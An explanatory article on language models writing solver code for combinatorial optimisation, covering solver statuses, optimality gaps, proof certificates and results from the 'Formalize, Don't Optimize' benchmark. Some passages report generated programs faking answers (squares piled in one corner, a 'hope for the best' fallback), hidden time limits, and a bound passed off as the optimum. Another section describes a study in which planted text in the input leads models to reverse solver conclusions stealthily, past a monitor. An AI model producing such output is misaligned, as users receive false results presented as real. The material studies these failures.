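# Native Solver Features or Hand-Written Algorithms: Getting Reliable Speed-Ups from Language-Model Code

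## The choice a model faces when asked for a faster solver

Many planning problems require choosing one combination from a finite but enormous number, such as an assignment of workers to shifts or vans to addresses. Programmers usually give such a problem to a solver, a general-purpose program that takes a formal description of the problem and searches for an answer. Language models can now write that description from an ordinary account of the problem, and they can also write their own search programs. When a user asks for a faster version, the model can either use features the solver already has or write its own bounds, shortcuts and search procedures, which may be quicker but may also be wrong.

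### Constraints, objectives and solvers

The simplest problems of this kind are constraint satisfaction problems. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) defines one as a triple (X, D, C): a set X of variables, a domain D of possible values for each variable, and a set C of constraints on which values may occur together. In one of its examples, five books stand on a shelf, with the blue book to the right of the yellow one. Each book becomes a variable with domain {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and the order of the two books becomes the constraint blue > yellow. An assignment that satisfies every constraint is feasible. A constrained optimisation problem adds an objective function f, such as profit or cost. *Learning Valid Dual Bounds in Constraint Programming* (Bessa, Dabert and colleagues, 2024) defines an optimal solution as a feasible one that also maximises f (or minimises it, if f is a cost).

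Trying every combination rarely works. Google's *Constraint Optimization*, a page in its solver documentation, describes a factory with three shifts a day and four employees, one of whom is off each day. That gives 24 possible assignments a day and 24⁷, or more than 4.5 billion, a week.

A much smaller problem is enough to show how a solver avoids this. Six tasks need cover, and a manager can buy any of four shifts:

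| Shift | Tasks it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| C | 5, 6, 1 | 1 |
| D | 2, 4, 6 | 2 |

Let $x_A$ equal 1 if the manager buys shift A and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the others. Each task then contributes one constraint, because at least one of the shifts that cover it has to be on:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & x_A + x_B + x_C + 2x_D \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_A + x_C \ge 1 \ \text{(task 1)}, \quad x_A + x_D \ge 1 \ \text{(task 2)}, \\
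& x_A + x_B \ge 1 \ \text{(task 3)}, \quad x_B + x_D \ge 1 \ \text{(task 4)}, \\
& x_B + x_C \ge 1 \ \text{(task 5)}, \quad x_C + x_D \ge 1 \ \text{(task 6)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The answer is easy to find by hand. Two shifts of three tasks each could cover all six tasks only if they had no task in common, and every pair has one: A and B share task 3, B and C share 5, A and C share 1, and D shares 2 with A, 4 with B and 6 with C. Any two shifts therefore cover five tasks at most. The cheapest three are A, B and C. Together they cover everything, so the optimum is 3. (Any other three also cover everything, but they include D and cost 4.)

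A solver finds the optimum by branching, propagation and bounding. Branching means trying one value for a variable and coming back later to try the other. Suppose the solver starts with $x_D = 0$. Only A and D cover task 2, so A has to be on. Task 4 forces B on in the same way, and task 6 forces C on. This removal of values that cannot appear in any solution is propagation, and here it produces a complete solution, at cost 3, after a single guess. Bessa and colleagues explain that most constraint programming solvers then look for a better solution by adding a constraint that the next one must beat the current one. This is bounding, and here it means a cost of at most 2. On the other branch, $x_D = 1$, shift D alone reaches that limit, so A, B and C must be off. Nobody then covers tasks 1, 3 and 5, so this branch contains no better solution. The two branches account for all sixteen combinations,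 so 3 is the optimal cost.

Bounding can reach the same conclusion without any search. If the manager could buy fractions of shifts, the cheapest plan would be half of each, at a cost of 2.5. (Multiplying the constraints for tasks 1, 3 and 5 by 1/6 and those for tasks 2, 4 and 6 by 2/3, then adding them up, gives $x_A + x_B + x_C + 2x_D \ge 2.5$, so no fractional plan costs less.) A plan with whole shifts cannot cost less than 2.5 either, and its cost is a whole number, so it must cost at least 3. The version of the problem that allows fractions is called its linear relaxation, and solvers for mixed-integer programming (MIP) rely on it. Classical constraint programming solvers have no equally general way to compute such a bound. Bessa and colleagues count this among the main reasons these solvers often perform worse than MIP solvers.

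Gurobi is a commercial MIP solver. Solvers like it often handle hundreds of thousands of variables and constraints, according to *The CP-SAT Primer*, an online guide, but they struggle with some problems that contain many logical conditions. CP-SAT, the main constraint solver in Google's free OR-Tools library, combines the two approaches. According to *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026), CP-SAT turns each inference from propagation into a logical clause, passes the clauses to an engine that learns from conflicts, and uses linear relaxations for its bounds. It also offers global constraints, which are single commands for common patterns such as "these tasks may not overlap on this machine". They prune more than the same rule written out pair by pair. MiniZinc is a modelling language with no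 search of its own. A user describes the problem in MiniZinc and then picks a solver, such as CP-SAT, to run it.

### One request, two answers

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (May 2026), Wang, Song and colleagues compared the code language models write with and without a request for speed. Their plain prompt for Python programs had one line of guidance, "produce a correct solver". In the other prompt, they told the model to use heuristics (rules of thumb that guide or shorten a search) whenever possible, and to add pruning, symmetry breaking and tight bounds on the objective.

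Suppose a model has already written the shift problem as above, for correctness only, and now receives the second kind of request. A natural first move is to build a decent plan quickly and give the solver a head start. The model takes A, sees that D would cover two new tasks at once, takes D, and adds B for task 5. The plan A, D, B is feasible and costs 4. There are two ways to pass the choice of D on to CP-SAT, and they look much alike:

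```python
model.AddHint(x["D"], 1)   # a suggestion the solver may ignore
model.Add(x["D"] == 1)     # a rule the solver must obey
```

With the hint, the solver may begin its search near the plan, but it can still switch D off, and it still returns 3. The equality changes the problem to one in which the manager has already paid for D, and the optimum of that problem is 4. CP-SAT will prove that 4 is optimal and report it without an error or warning.

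The hint is a native feature, meaning a function the solver provides, as are search strategies and global constraints. The equality is a hand-written substitute, meaning a bound, shortcut or search procedure that the model writes in place of what the solver would do. Wang and colleagues found both forms in generated code and traced them to the same habit of building a candidate answer separately and passing it to the solver. A bad hint can slow the solver, but a bad equality can remove the best answer, or every answer.

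A model can make the same mistake with bounds. Each shift covers three of the six tasks, so any plan needs at least two shifts. Adding that bound as a constraint would do no harm. But a model may treat the bound as the answer, fix the number of shifts at two and drop the objective, which leaves the problem with no solution. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex did this with a bus-driver scheduling problem. It set the number of shifts equal to a lower bound that came with the data and called it the "known optimal cardinality" in a comment.

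A model can also drop the solver and write the whole search in ordinary Python. A program that returned the first plan above would be very fast, but its users would pay 4 instead of 3.

Native features are safer, but not equally so. Used as intended, a hint or a search strategy changes only the order of the solver's search. A global constraint changes which answers are feasible, so a model that picks the wrong one, or applies it to the wrong variables, can still break a correct program.

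### Two lines of research

The two answers have separate histories. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorted 152 papers into those that use language models to formulate problems and those that use them to solve problems, and found that current methods rarely combine the two in one loop.

The first line of work began with arithmetic. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had a model write a short Python program for each word problem and left the calculation to the Python interpreter. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model got 72.0% of answers right this way, compared with 65.6% when it reasoned in prose. When the numbers in the questions were replaced with much larger ones, the gap widened to about 61% against 23%.

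Pan and colleagues then replaced the interpreter with logic and constraint solvers. Their model only translates the problem into symbols, and the solver does the reasoning. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why this should help. Solving a problem takes parsing, planning and execution, and a model that writes a program still has to plan the steps itself. If it writes down only the conditions that the answer must meet, a solver can do both the planning and the execution. On problems that call for systems of equations, this change raised accuracy from 43.4% to 69.4%. The percentages come from 2022 and 2023 models and are long out of date, but later systems still divide the work this way.

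Both groups acknowledge that the solver's answer is right only for the problem as the model wrote it down. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about PAL, where the interpreter runs the program as written, so any error the model made in translating the problem carries through to the answer.

In the second line of work, the model invents the algorithm. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch. The user supplies a function that scores answers, and usually a program skeleton with one part left open. The model receives two earlier versions of that part, one better than the other, and writes a new one. The system runs the result, discards programs that crash, time out or give invalid output, and uses the best of the rest in later prompts.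 After about a million samples, FunSearch had found, among other things, a record-sized eight-dimensional "cap set", a collection of points with no three in a line. The skeleton mattered a good deal here because it added a point only if the point broke no rule, so the cap set was valid even when a poor idea from the model made it small.

Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, greatly reduced the computation this process needs by having the model describe each idea in words before coding it. For online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible, their settings allow roughly 2,000 candidate programs, and the best one beat FunSearch's. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) extended the loop from single functions to whole codebases. It produced a scheduling heuristic for Google's data centres that recovers on average 0.7%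 of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports a 10.4% gain in routing efficiency at the logistics firm FM Logistic over already heavily optimised solutions.

None of these systems relies on the model's first draft. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, describes two main components, a model that proposes programs and an evaluator that the user typically provides. Someone who types "make this faster" into a coding assistant is asking for the kind of invention that the second line of work produces, but usually without the evaluator, the population of rival programs or the thousands of attempts. Wang and colleagues studied that situation, giving their models one attempt and up to four rounds of repair. The checks between rounds tested whether the program ran, finished in time and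 returned output in the right format, but not whether the answer was correct.

### The recommendation and its terms

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang and colleagues tried three models on 100 problems and found small typical gains in speed and a long tail of broken programs. They advise developers to "use the LLM primarily to formalize variables, constraints, and objectives for verified solvers", and to check separately any search optimisation the model writes before using it. This advice is less absolute than the title. Their conclusion allows "carefully scoped solver-native annotations", so a user may still ask for speed, preferably through the solver's own features. They limit the claim to models from late 2025 and to a few rounds of repair, and they exclude systems like FunSearch that generate and score programs in bulk.

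Following or ignoring this advice means trading off correctness, speed and regression risk. Correctness is how often the program returns a right answer, which for an optimisation problem means an optimal one. Speed is best measured on the cases that both the old and new versions get right, because a program that gives up early would otherwise look fast. Regression risk is the chance that the new version fails, or runs more slowly, on a case that the old one handled.

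Regression risk is the easiest to overlook, because a single test can miss it. Suppose that D costs 1 instead of 2 in the version of the shift problem that forces D on. Every set of three shifts then costs 3, so the forced version correctly returns 3. A developer who tested only with that price would accept the change, but the program would return a schedule that costs the manager too much once the price of D went up.

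## What a tested solver guarantees and what it does not

Wang and colleagues recommend "verified solvers". In the strict sense, a program is verified when someone has proved mathematically that its code meets its specification and a computer has checked the proof. No such proof exists for CP-SAT or Gurobi. People trust these solvers in a looser sense, because engineers have tested them for years and many users have run them on real problems and reported the faults. Code that a language model has just written has no such record. But a good record doesn't rule out bugs, and even a bug-free solver guarantees less than users tend to assume.

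### What each status asserts

A solver returns a status along with its answer. *Parameters*, a chapter of the CP-SAT guide, lists five statuses. The table applies them to the shift problem, where the cheapest plan buys shifts A, B and C at a cost of 3.

| Status | What the solver asserts | How it could arise in the shift problem |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMAL | The answer satisfies every constraint, and no answer is better by more than the gap setting allows | The solver returns A, B and C |
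| FEASIBLE | The answer satisfies every constraint, but may not be the best | Time runs out when the best plan so far is A, B and D, at cost 4 |
| INFEASIBLE | No answer satisfies every constraint | The manager allows only two shifts |
| UNKNOWN | Nothing: the solver has neither an answer nor a proof that none exists | Time runs out before the solver finds any plan |
| MODEL_INVALID | The model is badly formed | A constraint refers to a variable that does not exist |

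Generated code can easily confuse these solver statuses. A program that treats OPTIMAL and FEASIBLE alike may present a plan costing 4 as the cheapest when the solver hasn't proved that it is. One that prints "no schedule exists" whenever it has no plan to show will print this after a timeout, even if a schedule does exist.

Gurobi has more statuses, and some describe only why the solver stopped. After TIME_LIMIT, for example, a program has to check separately whether Gurobi found a feasible answer. INF_OR_UNBD means either no answer exists or the objective can improve without limit, and the solver has not determined which. In Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes*, OPTIMAL means optimal "subject to tolerances".

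A solver's status describes only the model it received. If that model contains a mistaken rule that forces shift D on, OPTIMAL at a cost of 4 means only that no solution to the mistaken model costs less. Such modelling errors seem to be far more common than solver faults. Wang and colleagues audited 750 cases in which a program using OR-Tools returned an answer that broke the original problem's rules, and traced all of them to a mistranslation of the problem.

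### When "optimal" means "close enough"

A solver that minimises cost keeps two numbers: the cost of the best plan so far and a lower bound that no plan can beat. It stops when they are close enough. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* gives the formula for the relative gap:

$$
\text{gap} = \frac{|\text{bound} - \text{best cost}|}{|\text{best cost}|}
$$

By default, Gurobi stops and reports an optimal result once the gap falls below 0.0001, according to Gurobi's *MIPGap*. If the best plan found so far costs $1,000,000 and the bound is $999,901, the gap is 0.000099. Gurobi can report that plan as optimal even if another would save $99. There may be no cheaper plan, because solvers often find the best plan early and spend the remaining time raising the bound.

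Few companies would mind losing $99 in a million, but the relative gap also depends on costs that the decision does not affect. In the shift problem, a plan costing 4 with a bound of 3 has a gap of 0.25, so the solver keeps searching. If someone adds a fixed overhead of 10,000 to the objective, the same plan costs 10,004 against a bound of 10,003. The gap is then just under 0.0001, so the solver reports the worse plan as optimal.

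CP-SAT also reports OPTIMAL when it reaches a gap limit set by the user. If a language model raises that limit to make a program faster, it changes what OPTIMAL means, but the reported status looks the same. The OR-Tools documentation suggests comparing the answer with the final bound to see the actual gap. It also states that when the objective takes only whole-number values, any absolute gap below 1 guarantees a true optimum.

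MIP solvers must also tolerate small constraint violations, because they compute with floating-point numbers, which keep only about sixteen significant digits. In floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3, so a solver that required exact equality would reject correct answers. Gurobi's *Parameter Groups* lists one tolerance for constraints and another for how far an integer variable's value may be from a whole number.

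These allowances can matter when a model contains very large numbers. Suppose a company can ship parcels from a depot only if it opens the depot, and a programmer writes this as $x \le 1{,}000{,}000\,y$, where $x$ is the number of parcels and $y$ is 1 for open and 0 for closed. If the solver accepts any value within 0.00001 of a whole number, then $y = 0.00001$ counts as closed but still allows the company to ship ten parcels. Replacing the million with the depot's capacity, say 500, reduces this to 0.005 of a parcel.

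Tolerances can also lead a solver to accept a solution to a problem that has none. No number is both at least 1 and at most 0.9999999, but a solver that allows violations of up to a millionth may accept $x = 1$. *RPX* (2026), which presents a system for checking rewritten MIP models in exact arithmetic, warns that exact results can differ from the status a solver reports in such borderline cases.

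CP-SAT works with whole numbers, so it largely avoids this trouble when the data are whole numbers. If the model contains fractions, CP-SAT first multiplies and rounds them. OR-Tools' *Interface SatParametersOrBuilder*, a list of the solver's settings, warns that the result may then not be the correct optimum.

### Wrong answers from solvers

Solvers contain ordinary programming mistakes too. In *Mutational Fuzz Testing for Constraint Modeling Systems*, Vanroose, Bleukx and colleagues (2024) looked for them in CPMpy, a Python library that translates constraints into input for various solvers, and in the solvers themselves. Testing a solver is hard when nobody knows the right answers, so the team started with 1,240 mostly small models that had at least one solution and altered them at random in ways that should leave the solutions unchanged. This combines fuzzing (testing with random inputs)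 with metamorphic testing (checking that a known change to the input has the expected effect on the output).

In the shift problem, for example, every valid plan covers tasks 1 and 2, so adding the rule "task 1 or task 2 must be covered" should not change the result. If the system then finds no plan, or a best cost other than 3, it has a bug.

The team found 52 bugs in about a year and a half, of which 29 were crashes of CPMpy. Crashes are a nuisance but don't mislead anyone. Thirteen were soundness bugs, in which the system gives a wrong answer. The team traced two of these to OR-Tools and three to MiniZinc, and the other eight lay outside the underlying solvers. So the code that translates a model for the solver deserves as much suspicion as the solver itself.

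It's harder to say how often an ordinary user would meet such a bug. In the final experiments, the team ran about 18 million altered models through OR-Tools, and about 28,500 checks failed, or roughly one in 650. But at most 14 distinct bugs caused these failures, some of them in CPMpy, and the altered models were much stranger than anything a scheduler would write. Only seven of the 1,240 starting models had an objective, and the tests did not alter the objectives, so the experiment is better evidence about wrongly rejected solutions than about wrong optima.

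Other kinds of solver have similar histories. SMT solvers, which handle logical formulas that include arithmetic and other data types, are common in software verification. *Once4All* (2025) mentions about 3,700 bug-triggering formulas that earlier researchers gathered from the issue trackers of major SMT solvers, including Z3 and cvc5. Many formulas can trigger the same bug, and some bugs cause crashes rather than wrong answers. For MIP solvers, *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) describes a tool that shrinks a failing problem while preserving the failure, so developers can find the cause.

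### Certificates

A user can check some answers without trusting the solver. To confirm that shifts A, B and C form a valid plan, the user checks that at least one of them covers each task. This check is equally easy however long the search took. Google's *C++ Reference* lists an OR-Tools function for it, `SolutionIsFeasible`.

Optimality is harder to check, because a plan alone doesn't prove that no cheaper plan exists. Trying all sixteen combinations would settle the shift problem, but 300 yes-or-no choices have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. For a problem that large, the solver has to supply a proof. The earlier argument from the linear relaxation is a proof of this kind. It uses a weighted sum of the six constraints to show that the cost is at least 2.5, which rounds up to 3. A program can check this just by redoing the arithmetic.

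The plan and the proof together certify that 3 is optimal. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) calls for certifying optimality claims this way, with both a solution that reaches the value and a refutation of anything better. A claim of infeasibility needs only a refutation.

Real proofs can run to millions of steps, so the solver writes them to a file as it searches, which is called proof logging. A separate checker then reads the original problem and the file and tests each step. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) explains that the checker rejects even a correct verdict if the solver reached it by flawed reasoning. Checkers are much simpler than solvers, so they are easier to get right.

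Proof logging is most mature for SAT solvers, which decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x or not y". Solvers in the main track of the annual SAT competition have had to produce proofs for about a decade. The usual format, DRAT, lists the clauses that the solver derived, so the checker must redo much of the reasoning. Google warns that DRAT proofs can reach gigabytes and take about as long to check as to find. A newer format, LRAT, adds a justification for each derived clause. According to the documentation of Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, this means the checker does not have to redo that reasoning.

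The shift problem needs a richer proof format because its objective is a weighted sum. VeriPB checks proofs about weighted sums of yes-or-no variables and allows the adding and rounding that the shift proof needs. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (2025) describes most earlier proof logging for such problems as far too slow for real use, and presents an efficient toolset that combines VeriPB with CakePB. CakePB is itself a formally verified checker (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB*, 2026), so "verified" has its strict meaning here. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) uses the same two tools to check SAT solvers written by AI agents.

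MIP has had a certificate format, VIPR, since 2017. The academic solver SCIP can write VIPR certificates in its exact mode, which computes with fractions instead of floating-point numbers. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes the solver's latest major release.

Proof support is less consistent among constraint solvers. CPMpy's table of supported solvers lists it for Pumpkin and GCS but not for OR-Tools. OR-Tools' CP-SAT solver does have its own settings for writing DRAT or LRAT proofs of the clauses it infers, and others for checking the proof when a problem has no solution. These may not cover a whole scheduling model, including its global constraints and objective. Someone who needs a certified optimum is better off with a solver built to produce one.

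Proof checking also finds bugs. In a preliminary test reported to EuroProofNet, a European research network, researchers fuzzed GCS, checked its proofs, and collected 44 that failed. Each failure pointed to a fault in either the solving code or the code that writes the proof. Checkers can have bugs too, and *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) thanks a colleague for fixing one in VeriPB.

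A larger limitation is that a proof starts from the constraints in the model, so even a correct proof may be about the wrong problem. *The Refutation Gap* acknowledges a similar limitation in its own work. Its encoding adds symmetry-breaking constraints, which keep only one of several interchangeable solutions, and the DRAT proof does not cover the argument that these constraints are safe.

### From the solver's answer to the user's

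A program can still report the wrong value after the solver has optimised the right model. *OptArgus* (2026), which presents a system for finding errors in optimisation code written by language models, describes such cases. Some programs maximise profit by minimising its negative but don't restore the sign afterwards. Others solve a series of models, as in week-by-week planning, and print a result from the wrong one. Recalculating the cost from the plan shown to the user catches many of these errors. For example, if the plan consists of A, B and C, which cost 1 each, the reported cost should be 3.

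A language model can also misstate the solver's result. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides the process into three steps. In formalisation, a model turns the question $q$ into a formula $\varphi$. In decision, a solver returns a verdict $v$ (satisfiable or unsatisfiable) with a certificate. In narration, a model turns the verdict into the answer the user reads. A fixed rule $\rho$ gives the conclusion that follows from each verdict. For example, if $\varphi$ describes a way for a safety property to fail, "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. Narration is faithful when the answer's conclusion equals $\rho(v)$. The certificate covers only the verdict, so it does not show that the narration is faithful.

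To measure the gap, Huang and Deng independently checked a set of verdicts and gave them to five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They then planted misleading text in the formula or in a note beside the result, as an attacker might do through a retrieved document. The models reversed the correct conclusion in 295 of 480 runs (61%), with rates ranging from 28% for Qwen-2.5-14B to 91% for gpt-oss-20B. A note that only implied that colleagues had already settled the matter, without giving a direct order, was among the most effective, with a reversal rate of 71%.

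In 57% of the reversals, the model stated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. Huang and Deng call these failures stealthy because a monitor that only compares the stated verdict with the real one will miss them. A stricter prompt, which told the model to distrust the formula and notes, cut reversals to 14%, but about half of the remaining ones were stealthy. When the planted text was written to anticipate the stricter prompt, the reversal rate rose to as much as 43%.

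The danger depends heavily on whether an attacker can insert text into the model's input. Without planted text, the models reversed only 4 of 240 conclusions, all of them by Llama-3.1-8B. A manager who schedules staff from the company's own data therefore faces little risk from this attack. Huang and Deng tested no frontier models, so their rates may not apply to stronger systems. Resistance to one kind of pressure also does not guarantee resistance to another. Planted text misled gpt-oss-20B more often than any other model, yet it never changed its conclusion when a user claimed to have worked out the opposite answer by hand.

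Huang and Deng's remedy is to have the program, rather than the model, state the conclusion. They prove that any monitor able to catch every reversal without false alarms must itself compute $\rho(v)$, so the program might as well print that value directly. For the shift problem, ordinary code would print the status, cost and chosen shifts from the solver's output, and the model would write only the explanation.

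## Writing a correct model before making it faster

Making a wrong program faster does not correct its answers. Wang and colleagues measured how often language models get the formulation right when prompted only for correctness. Even the best combination of language model and method gave no correct answer on 28% of test cases.

### The CP-SynC-XL experiment

The team collected 100 problems from two public libraries, CSPLib and PyCSP3, into a benchmark called CP-SynC-XL. Any feasible answer is enough for 58 of them, while the other 42 require the best one. The problems include bus-driver scheduling, warehouse location and puzzles such as nonograms.

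An instance is a problem with one set of data, such as a list of drivers and shifts. The benchmark's predecessor, CP-SynC, used one instance per problem, so a program could pass by getting a single case right. CP-SynC-XL has 4,577 instances, with a median of 60 per problem. The team found published instances for 13 problems and wrote generators for the others, which produce instances of increasing size. They dropped every instance that their reference solver could not settle within 256 seconds, which left 2,565. The results therefore describe cases that a good formulation can handle in about four minutes, and harder cases might turn out differently.

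Three language models were tested: OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. For each problem, they had to write a program that would work on any instance, using three approaches. In plain Python, they could use only the standard library and had to write the search themselves. With the OR-Tools Python interface, they stated the variables, constraints and objective, and the CP-SAT solver did the search. In MiniZinc, they wrote the formulation, followed by a short Python function that put the solver's values into the required output format. CP-SAT also solved the MiniZinc versions, so solver quality cannot explain a gap between MiniZinc and the OR-Tools interface.

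The team ran each method with the plain prompt and with the efficiency prompt, which asked for speed and had mixed effects on correctness. Both prompts banned two practices that had appeared in the language models' code in earlier runs. The first was setting a time limit inside the program, which cuts the search short without reporting it. The second was wrapping the call to OR-Tools in a fallback, so that a hand-written Python search took over on hard instances. Both bans are worth including in any prompt for solver code.

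Each program could go through up to four repair rounds, which tested it on a small instance and on a harder one that it had to finish within 30 seconds. According to the main text, neither test checked correctness, but the appendix contains a MiniZinc repair prompt that includes the checker's verdict. If the team used that prompt, MiniZinc received feedback on correctness that the other methods did not. Finally, the team ran the programs on every instance, with a limit of 256 seconds per instance.

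### What the plain prompt produced

The table gives the results for the plain prompt. A program "returns" an answer if the answer arrives in time and in the right format. Fidelity is the share of returned answers that pass the checker.

| Method | Language model | Returned | Correct | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.8% | 29.1% | 60.9% |
| Plain Python | GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.1% | 63.4% | 81.2% |
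| Plain Python | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.8% | 60.6% | 85.6% |
| OR-Tools interface | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.3% | 43.9% | 83.9% |
| OR-Tools interface | GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.6% | 70.2% | 89.3% |
| OR-Tools interface | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| MiniZinc | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.8% | 30.0% | 88.8% |
| MiniZinc | GPT-5.3-Codex | 56.5% | 52.2% | 92.4% |
| MiniZinc | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 54.4% | 92.5% |

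The paper's text doesn't always match these numbers. It ranks MiniZinc below plain Python for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is true only with the efficiency prompt. According to an appendix, 12.5% of GPT-5.3-Codex's MiniZinc answers are wrong, but the table implies 7.6%. The table is more reliable because its three columns are consistent.

For all three language models, the OR-Tools interface gives the most correct answers, beating plain Python by 7 to 15 percentage points and MiniZinc by 14 to 18. It beats plain Python because the language model no longer has to invent a search. The gap with MiniZinc comes almost entirely from missing answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to language models having seen far more Python than MiniZinc, which helps them write better formulations in Python.

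That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Most missing answers in the logs were timeouts, not crashes, so the typical failed program ran but was too slow. Clumsy MiniZinc could cause this, but so could the extra step of translating a MiniZinc formulation into simpler constraints for the solver.

MiniZinc has the highest fidelity because its answers must pass more checks before a user sees them. Plain Python returns whatever the hand-written procedure outputs. An answer from the OR-Tools interface at least satisfies every constraint that the language model wrote down. A MiniZinc formulation must also pass type and structure checks before the solver starts. But fidelity excludes missing answers, so it makes any method that fails to answer hard problems look better than it is.

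Whether OR-Tools or MiniZinc is the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Out of 1,000 instances, GPT-5.3-Codex would get 702 right and 84 wrong with the OR-Tools interface, and 522 right and 43 wrong with MiniZinc. Switching to MiniZinc avoids 41 wrong answers but loses 180 right ones, so it makes sense only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good.

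On a larger set of instances, the repair rounds slightly raised average correctness across the language models, from 43.5% to 47.1% with the OR-Tools interface and from 40.3% to 41.8% in plain Python. Nearly all the gain came from programs that had crashed or returned badly formatted output, because a program that runs but solves the wrong problem gives the repair loop no error to fix.

### How the checker judges an answer

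The checker judges an answer by fixing its values in a reference model, a trusted formulation of the same problem, and testing whether the constraints hold. If the problem has an objective, the checker also compares the answer with the best one.

Suppose a language model omits the constraint for task 6 in the shift problem, where the cheapest valid plan is A, B and C, at a cost of 3. The solver then returns A and B, at a cost of 2, and reports OPTIMAL. The checker sets $x_A = x_B = 1$ and $x_C = x_D = 0$ in the reference model, which leaves task 6 uncovered. The reference model has no solution with these values, so the verdict is UNSAT ("unsatisfiable"). This means that the reported plan is invalid, not that the problem has no solution or that the generated program reported none.

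Let $F_{\text{ref}}$ be the set of feasible answers in the reference model and $F_{\text{gen}}$ the set in the generated one. The verdict on the generated model depends on how the two sets overlap and on which answer the solver returns.

| Generated formulation | In the shift problem | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Too loose: $F_{\text{gen}}$ contains answers outside $F_{\text{ref}}$ | Omits task 6 and returns A and B | UNSAT, if the solver picks one of those answers |
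| Too tight: $F_{\text{gen}}$ is a smaller part of $F_{\text{ref}}$ | Forces D on and returns a plan costing 4 | Suboptimal, if the best answer is gone; otherwise correct |
| Contradictory: $F_{\text{gen}}$ is empty | Allows only two shifts | No solution |

For every language model, at least 84% of the wrong answers from the OR-Tools interface were UNSAT, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro all of them were. This suggests the usual fault is a formulation that permits too much.

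A loose formulation can also go undetected. If the language model omits task 5 instead of task 6, the lowest cost is still 3, but both the correct plan (A, B and C) and a plan that leaves task 5 uncovered (A and D) now achieve it. The checker detects the error only if the solver happens to return A and D, which is a good reason to test many instances. Comparing only the cost, as many other benchmarks do to score formulations, would never reveal the error, because both plans cost 3.

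### Four kinds of mistranslation

Wang and colleagues sorted the 750 wrong answers they traced to mistranslation into four mechanisms, M1 to M4. These answers came from the twelve problems with the most UNSAT verdicts, run with the plain prompt and the OR-Tools interface.

Dropped rules (M2) are the largest group, at 38%. The descriptions list four to ten rules, some in the middle of a paragraph, and a language model may include only seven of nine. CP-SAT then correctly solves a problem that is missing two rules. In the Coin Grid puzzle, each of the three language models failed on 25 instances for this reason.

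Another 36% come from the output format (M3). In the kidney exchange problem, a program has to match patients with donors and list who gives to whom. All three language models recorded an unmatched pair as giving to itself, which the reference model does not allow. It's debatable whether such an answer is wrong, since the matching itself may be fine and the description did not specify how to record unmatched pairs. The true rate of bad solutions could therefore be lower than the rate in the table. In a company, the same mismatch could still cause trouble when another program reads the output.

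In 16% of the failures, the language model formulated a famous problem instead of the one it was given (M1). For example, the travelling purchaser problem asks for the cheapest way to buy a list of goods from several towns, and the buyer may skip towns. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both used the formulation of the travelling salesman problem, which requires visiting every town.

The remaining 10% involve special values in the data (M4). In a problem based on the game Mario, the data give the fuel needed for each move, and 0 means the move is free. GPT-5.3-Codex took 0 to mean no route existed and so banned every free move.

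These shares are rough. The counts in the paper's table of problems add up to 736, not 750, though this hardly changes the percentages. A bigger discrepancy is that the audit assigns 339 failures to DeepSeek-V3.2, while the main results leave room for only about 215 wrong answers of any kind. Without DeepSeek-V3.2, dropped rules still lead with roughly 39%, followed by output format with 29%, special values with 20% and famous problems with 12%. The Mario example also doesn't fit its UNSAT verdict well, because a formulation that bans legal moves is too tight and should produce a suboptimal answer or none. The diagnoses of single programs therefore deserve some caution.

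All three language models failed at nearly the same rate on several problems. On kidney exchange, for instance, they failed 37, 36 and 35 times. Asking another language model would not have helped there, but a better description of the problem might have. Whoever writes the description can number the rules, explain every special value in the data, and say how the output should show an unused or unmatched item.

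### Search bugs and made-up answers

Plain Python programs have the same mistranslations, and their search code adds other bugs (M5). The program may discard a branch that contains the best answer, get the first step of a recursion wrong, or stop too early. In the cyclic bandwidth problem, incomplete searches stopped at a decent answer and returned it as final.

Other programs returned answers they had not found by searching. The perfect square problem asks for a way to pack small squares into a large one without overlaps. If there were more than 34 small squares, or the large square was more than 90 units wide, GPT-5.3-Codex's program returned an answer with every small square in the same corner. On smaller cases it searched up to a fixed number of steps and then did the same. It was wrong on 60 instances, whereas the audit lists no failures on this problem for the same language model with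 the OR-Tools interface. In a puzzle involving queens and a knight's path, DeepSeek-V3.2's program tried 20 random starts and then, under a comment that includes the words "hope for the best", listed the squares row by row.

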